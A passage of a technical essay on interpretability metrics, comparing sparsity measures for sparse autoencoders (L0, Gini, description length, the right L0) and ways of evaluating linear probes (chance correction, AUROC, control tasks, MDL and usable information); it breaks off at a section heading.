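Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tried to settle which measure is best by listing six criteria a measure should meet. They wrote for signal processing and took four of the criteria from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on inequality, with latents in place of people and values in place of wealth. The last column lists which of L0, L1, L1/L2, the Hoyer measure (1 minus the density above) and the Gini index meet each criterion.

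| Criterion | Example | Sparsity should | Met by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood: take from a larger value and give to a smaller one | (0, 1, 3, 5) becomes (0, 2, 3, 4) | Fall | L1/L2, Hoyer, Gini |
| Scaling: multiply every value | (0, 1, 3, 5) becomes (0, 2, 6, 10) | Stay the same | L0, L1/L2, Hoyer, Gini |
| Rising Tide: add a constant to every value | (1, 3, 5) becomes (1.5, 3.5, 5.5) | Fall | L1, L1/L2, Hoyer, Gini |
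| Cloning: add a copy of every value | (0, 1, 3, 5) becomes (0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5) | Stay the same | Gini |
| Bill Gates: make one value enormous | (0, 1, 3, 5) becomes (0, 1, 3, 20) | Rise | L1/L2, Hoyer, Gini |
| Babies: add zeros | (0, 1, 3, 5) becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5) | Rise | Hoyer, Gini |

Two entries differ from Hurley and Rickard's published table. Their version of L0 counts zeros, so it meets Babies, whereas a count of active latents doesn't. An algebra error also led them to conclude that L1/L2 fails Rising Tide. In the example, the ratio rises from 1.52 to 1.57, as the criterion requires, and a correct proof needs only the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Their table lists the Hoyer measure as meeting Rising Tide, even though it always gives the same ranking as L1/L2 for a fixed number of values.

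Of the 15 measures Hurley and Rickard compared, only the Gini index met all six criteria. Counting criteria somewhat exaggerates its advantage, because the criteria aren't independent. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that meets Robin Hood and Scaling also meets Bill Gates, and that any measure that meets Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning also meets Babies.

### Do the criteria suit activations?

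Scaling is the easiest to accept, because most layers largely ignore the length of an activation.

The Robin Hood criterion is reasonable if sparsity means concentration, but wrong if it means the number of latents to look up. It ranks (0, 1, 3, 5) as sparser than (0, 2, 3, 4), even though both involve the same three latents. It also assumes that a unit taken from one latent is equivalent to a unit given to another, which requires at least fixed decoder norms.

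Rising Tide suits an SAE, where zero means that a latent is off. Adding a constant would switch on the whole dictionary, and L0 would rise sharply. L0 fails the criterion only on examples without any zeros, like (1, 3, 5), which hardly ever occur in an SAE. The zero point of an MLP's output is arbitrary in models such as Pythia, so any sparsity score for that output that satisfies Rising Tide is also arbitrary. The density in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* is designed to violate the criterion. Training subtracts an offset from each latent and chooses the offset that makes the latent look sparsest.

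Under the "Bill Gates" criterion, a vector counts as sparser when one entry that is already large enough grows further. This is plausible for measuring concentration but risky in language models, where a few activations are enormous for reasons that have little to do with meaning. One huge latent can make an activation look sparse even if the prediction depends on 50 small ones.

Cloning and Babies are the hardest criteria to defend for SAEs. Cloning requires the score to stay the same when every latent is copied. If each copy's decoder direction is also halved, the reconstruction doesn't change, but twice as many latents are active at each position. Anyone who has to read those latents would want the score to reflect the increase, and Hurley and Rickard call this criterion arguable for some applications. Babies requires the score to rise when inactive latents are added. If an SAE has 1,000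 latents and only 100 are active at a typical position, all equally, its Gini index is 0.90. Adding 1,000 dead latents, which never activate on any input, raises the index to 0.95. Dead latents are a well-known training failure, so a score that rises when they are added is a poor guide to quality. The Gini index is a good measure of inequality, but most people want to know something else about an SAE.

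### An early test in language models

*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) sets three requirements for a score of how many features a typical activation contains. The score should stay the same when all activations grow by the same factor, and it should change smoothly when the activations change slightly. It should also be intuitive, meaning that if activations are sums of $k$ fully active features on average, the score should be about $k$.

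Instead of training an encoder, they searched directly for a dictionary $\Phi$, with directions of length 1, and coefficients $\alpha$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert X-\Phi\alpha\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_1\right),$$

where $X$ holds $n$ activations and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They then compared four scores.

| Score | How to compute it | Ignores overall scale? | Changes smoothly? |
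|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero entries | Average number of non-zero coefficients | Yes | No |
| Final loss | $\mathcal{L}$ | No | Yes |
| Average coefficient norm | L1 of the coefficients divided by the largest coefficient | Yes | Yes |
| Normalised loss | $\mathcal{L}$ divided by $\lambda$ times the largest coefficient | Only if $\lambda$ grows with the activations | Yes |

The final loss isn't comparable across layers or models because their activations differ in size. Suppose a decomposition has a squared error of 1, an L1 of 10 and a largest coefficient of 4, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The loss is 2. If every activation triples, the same decomposition has a squared error of 9 and an L1 of 30, so the loss is 12, although the decomposition is just as sparse. The normalised loss, which is the loss divided by $\lambda$ times the largest coefficient, is 5 before the change. Afterwards it is still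 5 if $\lambda$ also triples, but 10 if $\lambda$ stays at 0.1.

To test the scores, Deng and colleagues generated 256-dimensional artificial activations from 1,024 random feature directions. On average, $a$ features were active at once, each with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average coefficient norm and the normalised loss closely matched $a$ up to about 20 and then levelled off, while the number of non-zero entries was too high.

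However, this comparison favored the average coefficient norm because it assumed that sparsity depends on the strength of the features. Since the average strength was one half, Deng and colleagues took the correct answer to be $a/2$. A perfect count of the active features, $a$, would therefore have looked like an overestimate by a factor of two. The average coefficient norm divides a sum of about $a/2$ by a maximum close to 1, so it gives the "correct" answer almost by definition.

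Their second test is more convincing because it doesn't depend on that choice. They tested whether each score could distinguish sparse sums of features from three other kinds of data, such as Gaussian noise. The average coefficient norm and the normalised loss separated them clearly. The non-zero count failed to distinguish the sparse sums from data with occasional very large values, and the final loss failed to distinguish them from Gaussian noise.

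They then measured four small versions of BERT and found activations to be sparsest in the first and last layers. For these runs they used the same $\lambda$ at every layer of a model, so differences in scale between layers still affected the normalised loss somewhat. BERT normalises its activations after each layer, which should keep those differences small, but the learned gains can reintroduce some of them.

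### What L0 leaves out

An SAE can lower its L0 by having a larger dictionary with more specialised latents, down to the extreme case of one active latent at a time. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose charging for the dictionary as well. Imagine sending the active latents to someone who already has the decoder. For each one we must say which latent it is, which takes $\log_2 D$ bits for a dictionary of $D$ latents, and give its value to a precision of $B$ bits. The description length per position is then at most about

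$$\mathrm{L0}\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, the formula gives a description length of 1,405 bits. Sending the raw activation's 768 numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text takes about 2,006 bits. The published figure for that dictionary is 13,993 because the calculation multiplies the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. The SAE still has the shortest description of the three, but its advantage over the one-latent-per-text dictionary is much smaller than the paper suggests. The comparison is also biased toward the SAE, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance and the other two lose nothing.

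Description length can reverse a ranking by L0. Suppose SAE P has an L0 of 50 and about a million latents ($2^{20}$), and SAE Q has an L0 of 62 and 16,384 latents ($2^{14}$). At 7 bits per value, P needs 1,350 bits and Q needs 1,302, so Q has the shorter description. At 16 bits per value, P needs 1,800 and Q needs 1,860, so the choice of precision can also decide the ranking. Ayonrinde and colleagues sensibly round the values as coarsely as possible without raising the reconstruction error beyond a fixed tolerance.

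L0 can be lower for the wrong dictionary even when reconstruction is equally good. Suppose features A and B each occur at 10% of positions, independently of each other. An SAE with one latent for each has an average L0 of 0.20. An SAE with three latents, for "only A", "only B" and "both", has an average L0 of 0.19, and splitting features this way always lowers L0. Description length gives the opposite ranking here. With the most efficient code for whether each latent is on, the two-latent version takes 0.938 bits per position and the three-latent version takes 0.954. If A and B occurred together at 8% of positions, the three-latent version would take only 0.685 bits, so a separate latent for "both" would be worthwhile.

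A similar problem arises with categories. Suppose 20% of positions mention an animal and half of those animals are birds. Latents for "bird" and "other animal" are never on together, so L0 is 0.20. Latents for "animal" and "bird" give an L0 of 0.30, but the description can be shorter (0.92 bits per position against 0.94) because we only need to encode "bird" when "animal" is on. L0 therefore favors the first pair, although most people would find the second more natural.

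Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their criterion on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. SAEs with a lower L0 had latents that looked like whole digits, and those with a higher L0 had latents that looked like small fragments. This is encouraging, but it comes from inspecting a sample of latents from one simple dataset. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that the method compares only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. Changing L0 at a fixed dictionary width changes the error, so the method can't choose an L0 for a given width.

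### Is there a right L0?

Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice that trades sparsity against reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE whose L0 is too low learns the wrong latents.

In one experiment, SAEs with 50 latents were trained on artificial activations built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed several features, though many were still right. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

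A small case from the proof shows why. Feature 1 occurs alone 40% of the time, features 1 and 2 occur together 40% of the time, and neither occurs the other 20%. Each has strength 1, their directions are perpendicular, and the SAE may use only one latent at a time. A latent that points exactly along feature 1 misses feature 2 whenever both occur, so its average squared error is 0.40. A latent that points partly towards feature 2, along (0.83, 0.55), is slightly wrong whenever either feature occurs, but its average squared error is 0.15. Training for low error therefore favours the latent that mixes the two features.

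The same thing happened with the 50 features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. The standard plot of reconstruction against L0 would therefore rank the trained SAE well above the correct one.

For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to rely on indirect signs. Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, and in the artificial data the average absolute cosine between decoder directions was lowest when L0 was right. In the SAEs they trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, each with 32,768 latents, this cosine rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Probes that used only a few latents also did best at an L0 of around 200. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

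The evidence for 200 is suggestive but not precise. At one layer of Gemma, the cosine was almost flat over a wide range, and its minimum was above the value where probing worked best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore use the point just before the sharp rise, and recommend the cosine mainly for ruling out values that are too low. There may also be no single right value for all latents, since at an L0 of 750 some seemed to be active too often and others too rarely.

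The right L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. When the SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features that are active at once. A claim about the right L0 for layer 12 is therefore incomplete without the dictionary width.

It may also depend on what counts as right. Chanin describes two scores for artificial data with known features. One pairs latents with true features and averages the cosines between their directions, so it depends only on where the latents point. The other, F1, depends only on when the latents are active. It combines each latent's precision (how often its feature is present when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when its feature is present).

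An L0 that gives a good direction score can give a poor F1. In the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench*, an average of 34 features are active at once. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a direction score for four SAE designs on this benchmark, and all four scored higher at an L0 of 100 than at 20. For the TopK design, the score rose from 0.644 to 0.825. But if 100 latents stand for 100 different features and only 34 features are present, at least 66 of the latents are active when they shouldn't be. Precision over all activations can then be at most 34%, which limits F1 to about 0.51. The best design in *SynthSAEBench* reached an F1 of 0.88 with an L0 somewhere between 15 and 45. The direction score might still peak near 34, since only two values were tested, but the higher score at 100 gives no sign of the incorrect activations that would lower F1.

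A lower L0 is therefore better only above the right value, where reducing L0 removes activity that shouldn't be there. Below that value, reducing L0 makes the latents worse, and even a better reconstruction at the same L0 may come from mixing features. The lower L0 that Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported for their design shows that it represents activations with fewer active latents, but not that those latents are closer to the network's features. Many comparisons between SAEs use values of L0 at which an SAE could have fewer active latents without matching the network's features more closely.

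An L0 that is set too high is easier to fix than one that is set too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started some SAEs at an L0 of 20 and others at 2, and gradually moved both to the correct value of 11 during training. The SAEs that started at 20 learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 still had many wrong ones at the end.

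## Probe accuracy and what it depends on

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took high probe accuracy as a sign that an SAE's L0 was about right, and researchers rely on it in many other arguments about what networks represent. Accuracy is the proportion of new examples that a probe labels correctly. People usually conclude from high accuracy that a layer "encodes" some property, such as whether a word is a noun. But accuracy also depends on how common each label is, what kind of classifier the probe is, how strongly training penalises large weights, how many examples the probe learns from, and which threshold separates a yes from a no.

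### Guessing and thresholds

Suppose one probe is 90% accurate at detecting questions and another is 80% accurate at detecting the past tense. If 85% of the sentences in the question dataset aren't questions, a probe that always answered "not a question" would be 85% accurate. If half the sentences in the other dataset are in the past tense, always giving the same answer would be only 50% accurate. A chance-corrected score measures how much of the distance from guessing to perfection a probe covers:

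$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{accuracy of guessing}}{1-\text{accuracy of guessing}}.$$

The question probe covers a third of the distance and the past-tense probe covers three fifths, so the order reverses.

As with loss recovered at a single site, the correction can't change the ranking of layers tested on the same examples, but it can change the ranking of two properties. The corrected score also depends on the choice of baseline. Someone who answered "question" at random 15% of the time would be right about 74.5% of the sentences. Measured from that baseline, the question probe covers 61% of the distance to perfect accuracy, slightly more than the past-tense probe's 60%. Always giving the more common answer is the better baseline, because no other strategy that ignores the activations is more accurate.

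A probe's accuracy also depends on the threshold. Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two false ones 0.7 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5 it is 50% accurate, and with a threshold of 0.75 it is 100% accurate. Many papers avoid this problem by using AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUROC is 1 in this example, and 0.5 for guessing. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that no strictly increasing rescaling of the scores can change AUROC, so it is meaningful even if the scores are only ordinal. Such a rescaling can change the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome.

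AUROC also doesn't depend on how common the positive examples are. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses it for this reason to compare probes that detect wrong tool calls in models with different error rates. But the error rate matters a great deal when a probe is used as an alarm. A probe that catches 90% of wrong calls and raises a false alarm on 10% of correct ones is right in 90% of its alarms when half the calls are wrong, but in only 8% when one call in a hundred is wrong.

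The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on a model's error rate, because precision is the share of alarms that are justified. Guessing gives an AUPR equal to the error rate, so *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* divides AUPR by that rate to compare models. Guessing then scores 1 for every model, but the highest possible score still differs. A perfect probe scores 2 on a model that gets half its calls wrong and 10 on a model that gets a tenth wrong. A mediocre probe with an AUPR of 0.3 on the second model would score 3, which is higher than a perfect probe's score on the first.

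### Control tasks

A probe can also beat guessing by learning the task itself. The word "the" is always a determiner, so a probe that can recognise the word from its activation can memorise the label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests how much probes can do this way by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

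The tests used ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. With 45 possible labels, a linear probe on layer 1 was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% accurate on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was 97.3% accurate on the real task, but its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy only to 97.2%. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, switches off random units during training. It slightly lowered the larger probe's selectivity, to 4.1.

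Selectivity also changed the order of ELMo's two layers. These are the results for linear probes, in percent, with a last column that uses control accuracy as the baseline in the formula above:

| Activations | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Share of the distance from control accuracy to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 84.8 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 90.3 |
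| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 90.2 |

Layer 1 has higher accuracy than layer 2, which hardly improves on a network with random weights, but layer 2 is clearly the most selective. It is more selective than layer 1 because accuracy on the control task falls by 6.0 points from layer 1 to layer 2, while accuracy on the real task falls by only 0.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise in layer 1, which is closer to the input, so probes there can rely more on word identity. This is a plausible explanation of why the scores differ, but it doesn't settle which layer represents parts of speech better, and Hewitt and Liang leave that question open.

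The reversal also depends on subtraction. If we divide by the remaining distance as well, the two layers tie. For the probe with 1,000 hidden units, layer 2 stays ahead with or without the division. When Hewitt and Liang probed for grammatical links between words with a bilinear probe, selectivity was 6.7 at layer 1 and 6.2 at layer 2, although they describe layer 2 as more selective with every probe.

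### What the control subtracts

A selectivity of zero means that a probe does equally well on the real task and the control task, not that the layer contains nothing about the property. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that, for properties of short word sequences, the control probe did worse than always predicting the average. Its $R^2$ (the share of variance it explains) was therefore negative, and subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. For two properties of sentence structure, selectivity was negative throughout training, because those properties depend on context and labels attached to words are easier to learn. It still rose steadily as the model trained. It is meaningful to say that selectivity rose, but "twice as selective" doesn't mean that the layer contains twice as much of anything.

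Low selectivity can also occur when a probe reads the representation well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. It was the least selective probe in the comparison, with a control accuracy of 74.48%, only 19.80 points below its real accuracy. Another test in the same paper had shown the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that control accuracy reflects the probe alone. A probe can memorise a label for each word only if the representation distinguishes the words, so control accuracy depends partly on the representation.

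Papers use "control task" for different procedures. Barez and colleagues describe it as assigning random labels to inputs, without requiring each word to keep the same label. If the labels are random for every example, a probe can't predict them on new data, and selectivity becomes accuracy minus chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences, and its control probes stayed within about 0.002 of the baseline, as expected. That procedure is a good check for leaks between training and test data, but it can't detect a probe that has memorised words.

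The best recent controls target the shortcut available in the particular task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves only each position's success rate to learn. A control that assigns a random label to each word would not have accounted for position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled-label control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

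### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to learn a property as well as how well the probe predicts it. Like the description length of an SAE, their score is the number of bits in a message. The sender and receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them. Sending a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the score also includes the bits needed to communicate it.

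The online code pays for the probe indirectly. The sender transmits a small block of labels without any probe, and both people train the same probe on it. They use this probe to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. If there are $K$ possible labels and the blocks are $B_1,\dots,B_m$, the total is

$$|B_1|\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{m}\,\sum_{i\in B_j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i\mid x_i)},$$

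where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $q_{j-1}(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $j-1$ blocks gives to the correct label $y_i$ for the activation $x_i$. A representation from which a probe learns quickly gets a short code. The variational code instead charges for the probe's weights directly, and charges less for weights that don't need to be precise.

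For parts of speech in ELMo, the variational code needed 85 kilobits with layer 1 and 103 with layer 2, so layer 1 is better by description length as well as by accuracy. The ranking by description length was also more stable across random seeds. Layer 1 had the higher accuracy with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and layer 2 with another (97.48% against 97.38%), but layer 1 had the shorter description length with all five.

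Voita and Titov's results contradict the ranking by selectivity. The disagreement is over whether a layer should get credit for making random labels hard to learn, not over the change from accuracy to bits. The control labels needed 470 kilobits with layer 1 and 612 with layer 2. Selectivity is the difference between accuracy on the real labels and on the control labels. The corresponding difference in code length is 385 kilobits for layer 1 and 509 for layer 2, so layer 2 still ranks higher.

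Description length shows a difference that accuracy doesn't show. The variational code removes unneeded units during training. With layer 1, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real labels, but only to 272 and 260 for the control labels. Voita and Titov go too far when they call accuracy wrong at layer 0, where probes scored 93.7% on the real task and 96.3% on the control task. Layer 0 represents words without their context. A control label depends only on the word, whereas a real label can also depend on context, since "love" can be a noun or a verb. The control labels are therefore more predictable from layer 0, although they are harder to learn, with a description length of 267 kilobits against 163 for the real labels.

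The choice of code can also change a ranking. The variational and online codes usually agree, but for labelling names of people and places, the variational code was shorter for layer 1 (27 kilobits, against 30 for layer 2) and the online code was shorter for layer 2 (26, against 27 for layer 1).

The ranking may also depend on the amount of data. Suppose we send 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and the first 100 take 1 bit each with either layer. With layer P, the next 400 take 0.5 bits each and the last 500 take 0.2 each, for a total of 400 bits. With layer Q, they take 0.8 and 0.15, for a total of 495. P has the shorter code, although the final probe on Q predicts better. If we send another 2,000 labels at the final rates, Q has the shorter code, with a total of 795 bits to P's 800. So a description length should be reported with the number of labels, just as an L0 should be reported with the dictionary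 width.

### Why a perfect probe tells us nothing about the layer

Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate what the representation encodes from what the probe has learned. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that this is a false dichotomy. They take "how much does the representation $R$ encode about the property $T$?" to mean the mutual information between them,

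$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R),$$

which is how much knowing $R$ reduces the uncertainty about $T$. The average loss of any probe is at least $H(T\mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the bound gets tighter as the probe improves. On this view we should always use the best probe we can train, however complex, and have no reason to penalise memorisation. Pimentel and colleagues add that knowing which words are nouns is part of knowing a language, and that a simple look-up table would be the ideal probe for a control task.

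The same argument also counts against probing itself. Processing a sentence can't add information about its grammar. If every sentence produces different activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore give the same result for every layer that keeps sentences distinct, including the layers of an untrained network, and would only measure a fact about language.

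*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) has since proved the assumption that different inputs produce different activations, for transformers under certain conditions. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that GPT-2 meets those conditions, and treats recovering the text from activations efficiently as the remaining difficulty.

Real probes are far from perfect, as Pimentel and colleagues' own experiment shows. They compared BERT's activations with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in 11 languages. The estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. BERT's activations can't actually contain less of this information, because they also determine which word it is, and the word determines its fastText vector. The estimates were too low because the probes were trained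 on limited data, so the experiment partly measured how easy the information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

### Information that a given probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition. Their example is an encrypted message. It contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the original text, but someone who can't decrypt it can't use any of that. They therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all linear ones:

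$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach when given $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ is the lowest that any can reach without it. The definition therefore includes a correction for guessing. If the family contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. For a suitable linear family, it is $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of the target. Processing can create usable information, as decryption does, so Pimentel and colleagues' argument no longer implies that all layers are equally informative.

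The claim that one layer encodes a property better than another is true or false only relative to a specified family of probes. Suppose the property is whether two independent yes-or-no inputs differ. Layer P holds the two inputs in separate coordinates, and layer Q has a single coordinate that gives the answer but is wrong 10% of the time. A linear probe gets 0 bits from P and 0.53 bits from Q, so Q encodes the property better for linear probes. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two inputs, so it gets the full 1 bit from P and still 0.53 from Q, which makes P better for probes of that kind.

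Superposition has the same effect. Shi and colleagues discuss two rarely active features that share one dimension. A decoder with a ReLU can recover both with an $R^2$ close to 1, but no linear decoder gets above one half.

A rich enough family of probes also favours early layers. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, point out that a layer's output can always be computed from its input, but it may be impossible to recover the input from the output. If the family includes probes that apply the rest of the network before predicting, a later layer can never have more usable information than an earlier one. Alain and Bengio's finding that the error of linear probes fell with depth in ResNet-50 therefore shows that the network makes information about the image easier to read, though it may also discard some of it.

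One argument for linear probes in transformers is that attention heads and MLP layers also begin by applying a linear map to their input. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because MLP layers then apply a nonlinear function to the result. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that the field has no consensus on how complex a probe should be, and reports results for both linear and MLP probes.

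A trained probe may also perform worse than the best one in its family. In *Refit the Probe*, which studied small models on symbolic tasks, an MLP probe scored 0.525 in one case where a linear probe scored 0.560, although MLPs can express at least as much. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) reports on a model that answers four-choice questions about images. A linear probe for the answer was right 66% of the time, 41 points above chance, but its loss was 1.307 nats, higher than the 1.267 from ignoring the activations and using only the frequency of each answer. That loss implies a negative amount of usable information in the activations. The paper attributes this to predictions that were mostly right but very unsure. Rescaling the probe's scores to make it more confident would lower the loss without changing any answers, so accuracy is the better guide here to what a linear probe could use.

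### What a penalty on the weights changes

Without a penalty, a linear probe can compensate for any invertible linear map of the activations by changing its weights, and for any shift by changing its bias. But the new weights usually have a different sum of squares, so an L2 penalty, which is proportional to that sum, changes too. Yao and colleagues conclude that only isometries leave a probe with an L2 penalty unaffected.

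A change of scale is enough to see the effect. Suppose we want to predict a quantity $y$ with variance 1, and one coordinate of the activation is exactly $sy$. We choose the weight $w$ to minimise the average of $(y-wsy)^2$ plus the penalty $w^2$. The best prediction is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+1}\,y.$$

$R^2$ is 2% with $s=0.1$, 75% with $s=1$, and 99.99% with $s=10$, even though the coordinate determines $y$ completely in all three cases.

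Residual stream vectors get longer with depth, as Yao and colleagues note, so a fixed penalty becomes weaker from layer to layer, and accuracy could rise even if nothing became easier to read. Choosing the penalty separately for each layer helps if the range is wide enough. *Where meaning lives* (2026), which looks for the layers that best predict psychological ratings of words, chose penalties between 1,000 and 10,000. The right penalty grows with the square of the activations' scale, so this tenfold range can make up for only about a 3.2-fold difference in scale. Rescaling the activations at every layer to the same overall size before training removes the problem. Rescaling each coordinate separately also works, but the result then depends on the choice of axes.

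### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

SAE latents should be a good test of these methods, because each latent is supposed to correspond to a concept. If they do, a probe that uses a few latents should learn a concept from less data than a probe on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They scored probes by AUROC, mainly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

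"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to five methods for raw activations improved accuracy on 113 datasets. It chose the best method for each dataset on validation data and then measured that method on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. There were many possible SAE probes, so picking the best one by its test score would have given SAEs an unfair advantage. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the datasets, but adding SAEs slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them didn't meaningfully help when data were scarce or classes were unbalanced. When some labels were wrong, SAE probes did no better than ordinary logistic regression in direct comparisons.

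The measured advantage of SAE probes depended heavily on the baseline. When every probe used only the last token of a text, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When SAE probes could use the highest value of each latent over the whole text, they won on 19.6%. Kantamneni and colleagues then let the ordinary probes use the whole text too, through a simple attention mechanism, and the figure fell to 8.7%. They report using 60 datasets for this comparison, but the three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the exact figures depend on a handful of datasets. Even so, most of the apparent advantage came from using more of the text.

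Some probes did well for the wrong reason. One SAE latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on a French translation of the text. Another distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. ChatGPT's texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. An ordinary probe had picked up the same flaw, so the problem isn't peculiar to SAEs.

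### Baselines in recent work

An easy way to check whether a probe's accuracy could come from surface features is to compare it with a classifier that has no access to the activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe to choose the best of four answers that a model had written. On 39 questions with both right and wrong answers, the probe picked a right one 34 times, against 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features, such as an answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line, picked a right one 35 times. The probe's result therefore gives no evidence that the activations contained anything more useful than the length and layout of the answers.

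The baseline can also come from another model. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe on a model with 70 billion parameters predicted a kind of derailed response with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.866. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a much smaller model that never gives such responses, because the prompts that cause them are more ambiguous and both models represent that ambiguity. The large model's probe covers 73% of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy, but 52% of the gap between the small model's score and perfect accuracy. According to the paper, the larger model may only be representing the same prompts in more detail.

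It is now good practice to report the raw score beside the baseline rather than only their difference, as *Where meaning lives* does with $R^2$ and selectivity. Readers can then see whether a layer's selectivity rose because the probe did better on the task or because it did worse on the control. It also helps to count independent test items. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes selectivities of 0.20 or more as robust on test sets of about 80 examples, but for some tasks these are only 10 inputs, each in 8 templates, so two inputs could account for a difference of 0.20.

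Reporting several metrics is also worthwhile, but it protects only against problems with the metrics. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested detectors that classify whether a text breaks a given rule. One detector beat a baseline based on the words alone in 15 to 18 of 20 domains, depending on the metric. The four metrics included AUROC and the false-alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of violations. Deleting the rule or replacing it with a different one caused no significant loss in any domain on any metric, so the good scores can't have come from comparing the text with the rule.

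## Whether a score repeats and tracks what it is named for

A score can pass every test of invariance and still be worthless. One example is the share of an SAE's latents that are active at an odd number of positions in a fixed text of a million tokens. Reordering or rescaling the latents doesn't change this score, and neither does rotating the residual stream and adapting the SAE to match. The score has no unit and involves no random choices, so it repeats exactly. If two SAEs have 65,000 live latents each, their scores will typically differ by about 0.002, and the same SAE will score higher every time. Chanin makes the same point about benchmarks, noting that an arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents would pass tests for noise and for telling SAEs apart.

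### Reliability and validity for an SAE score

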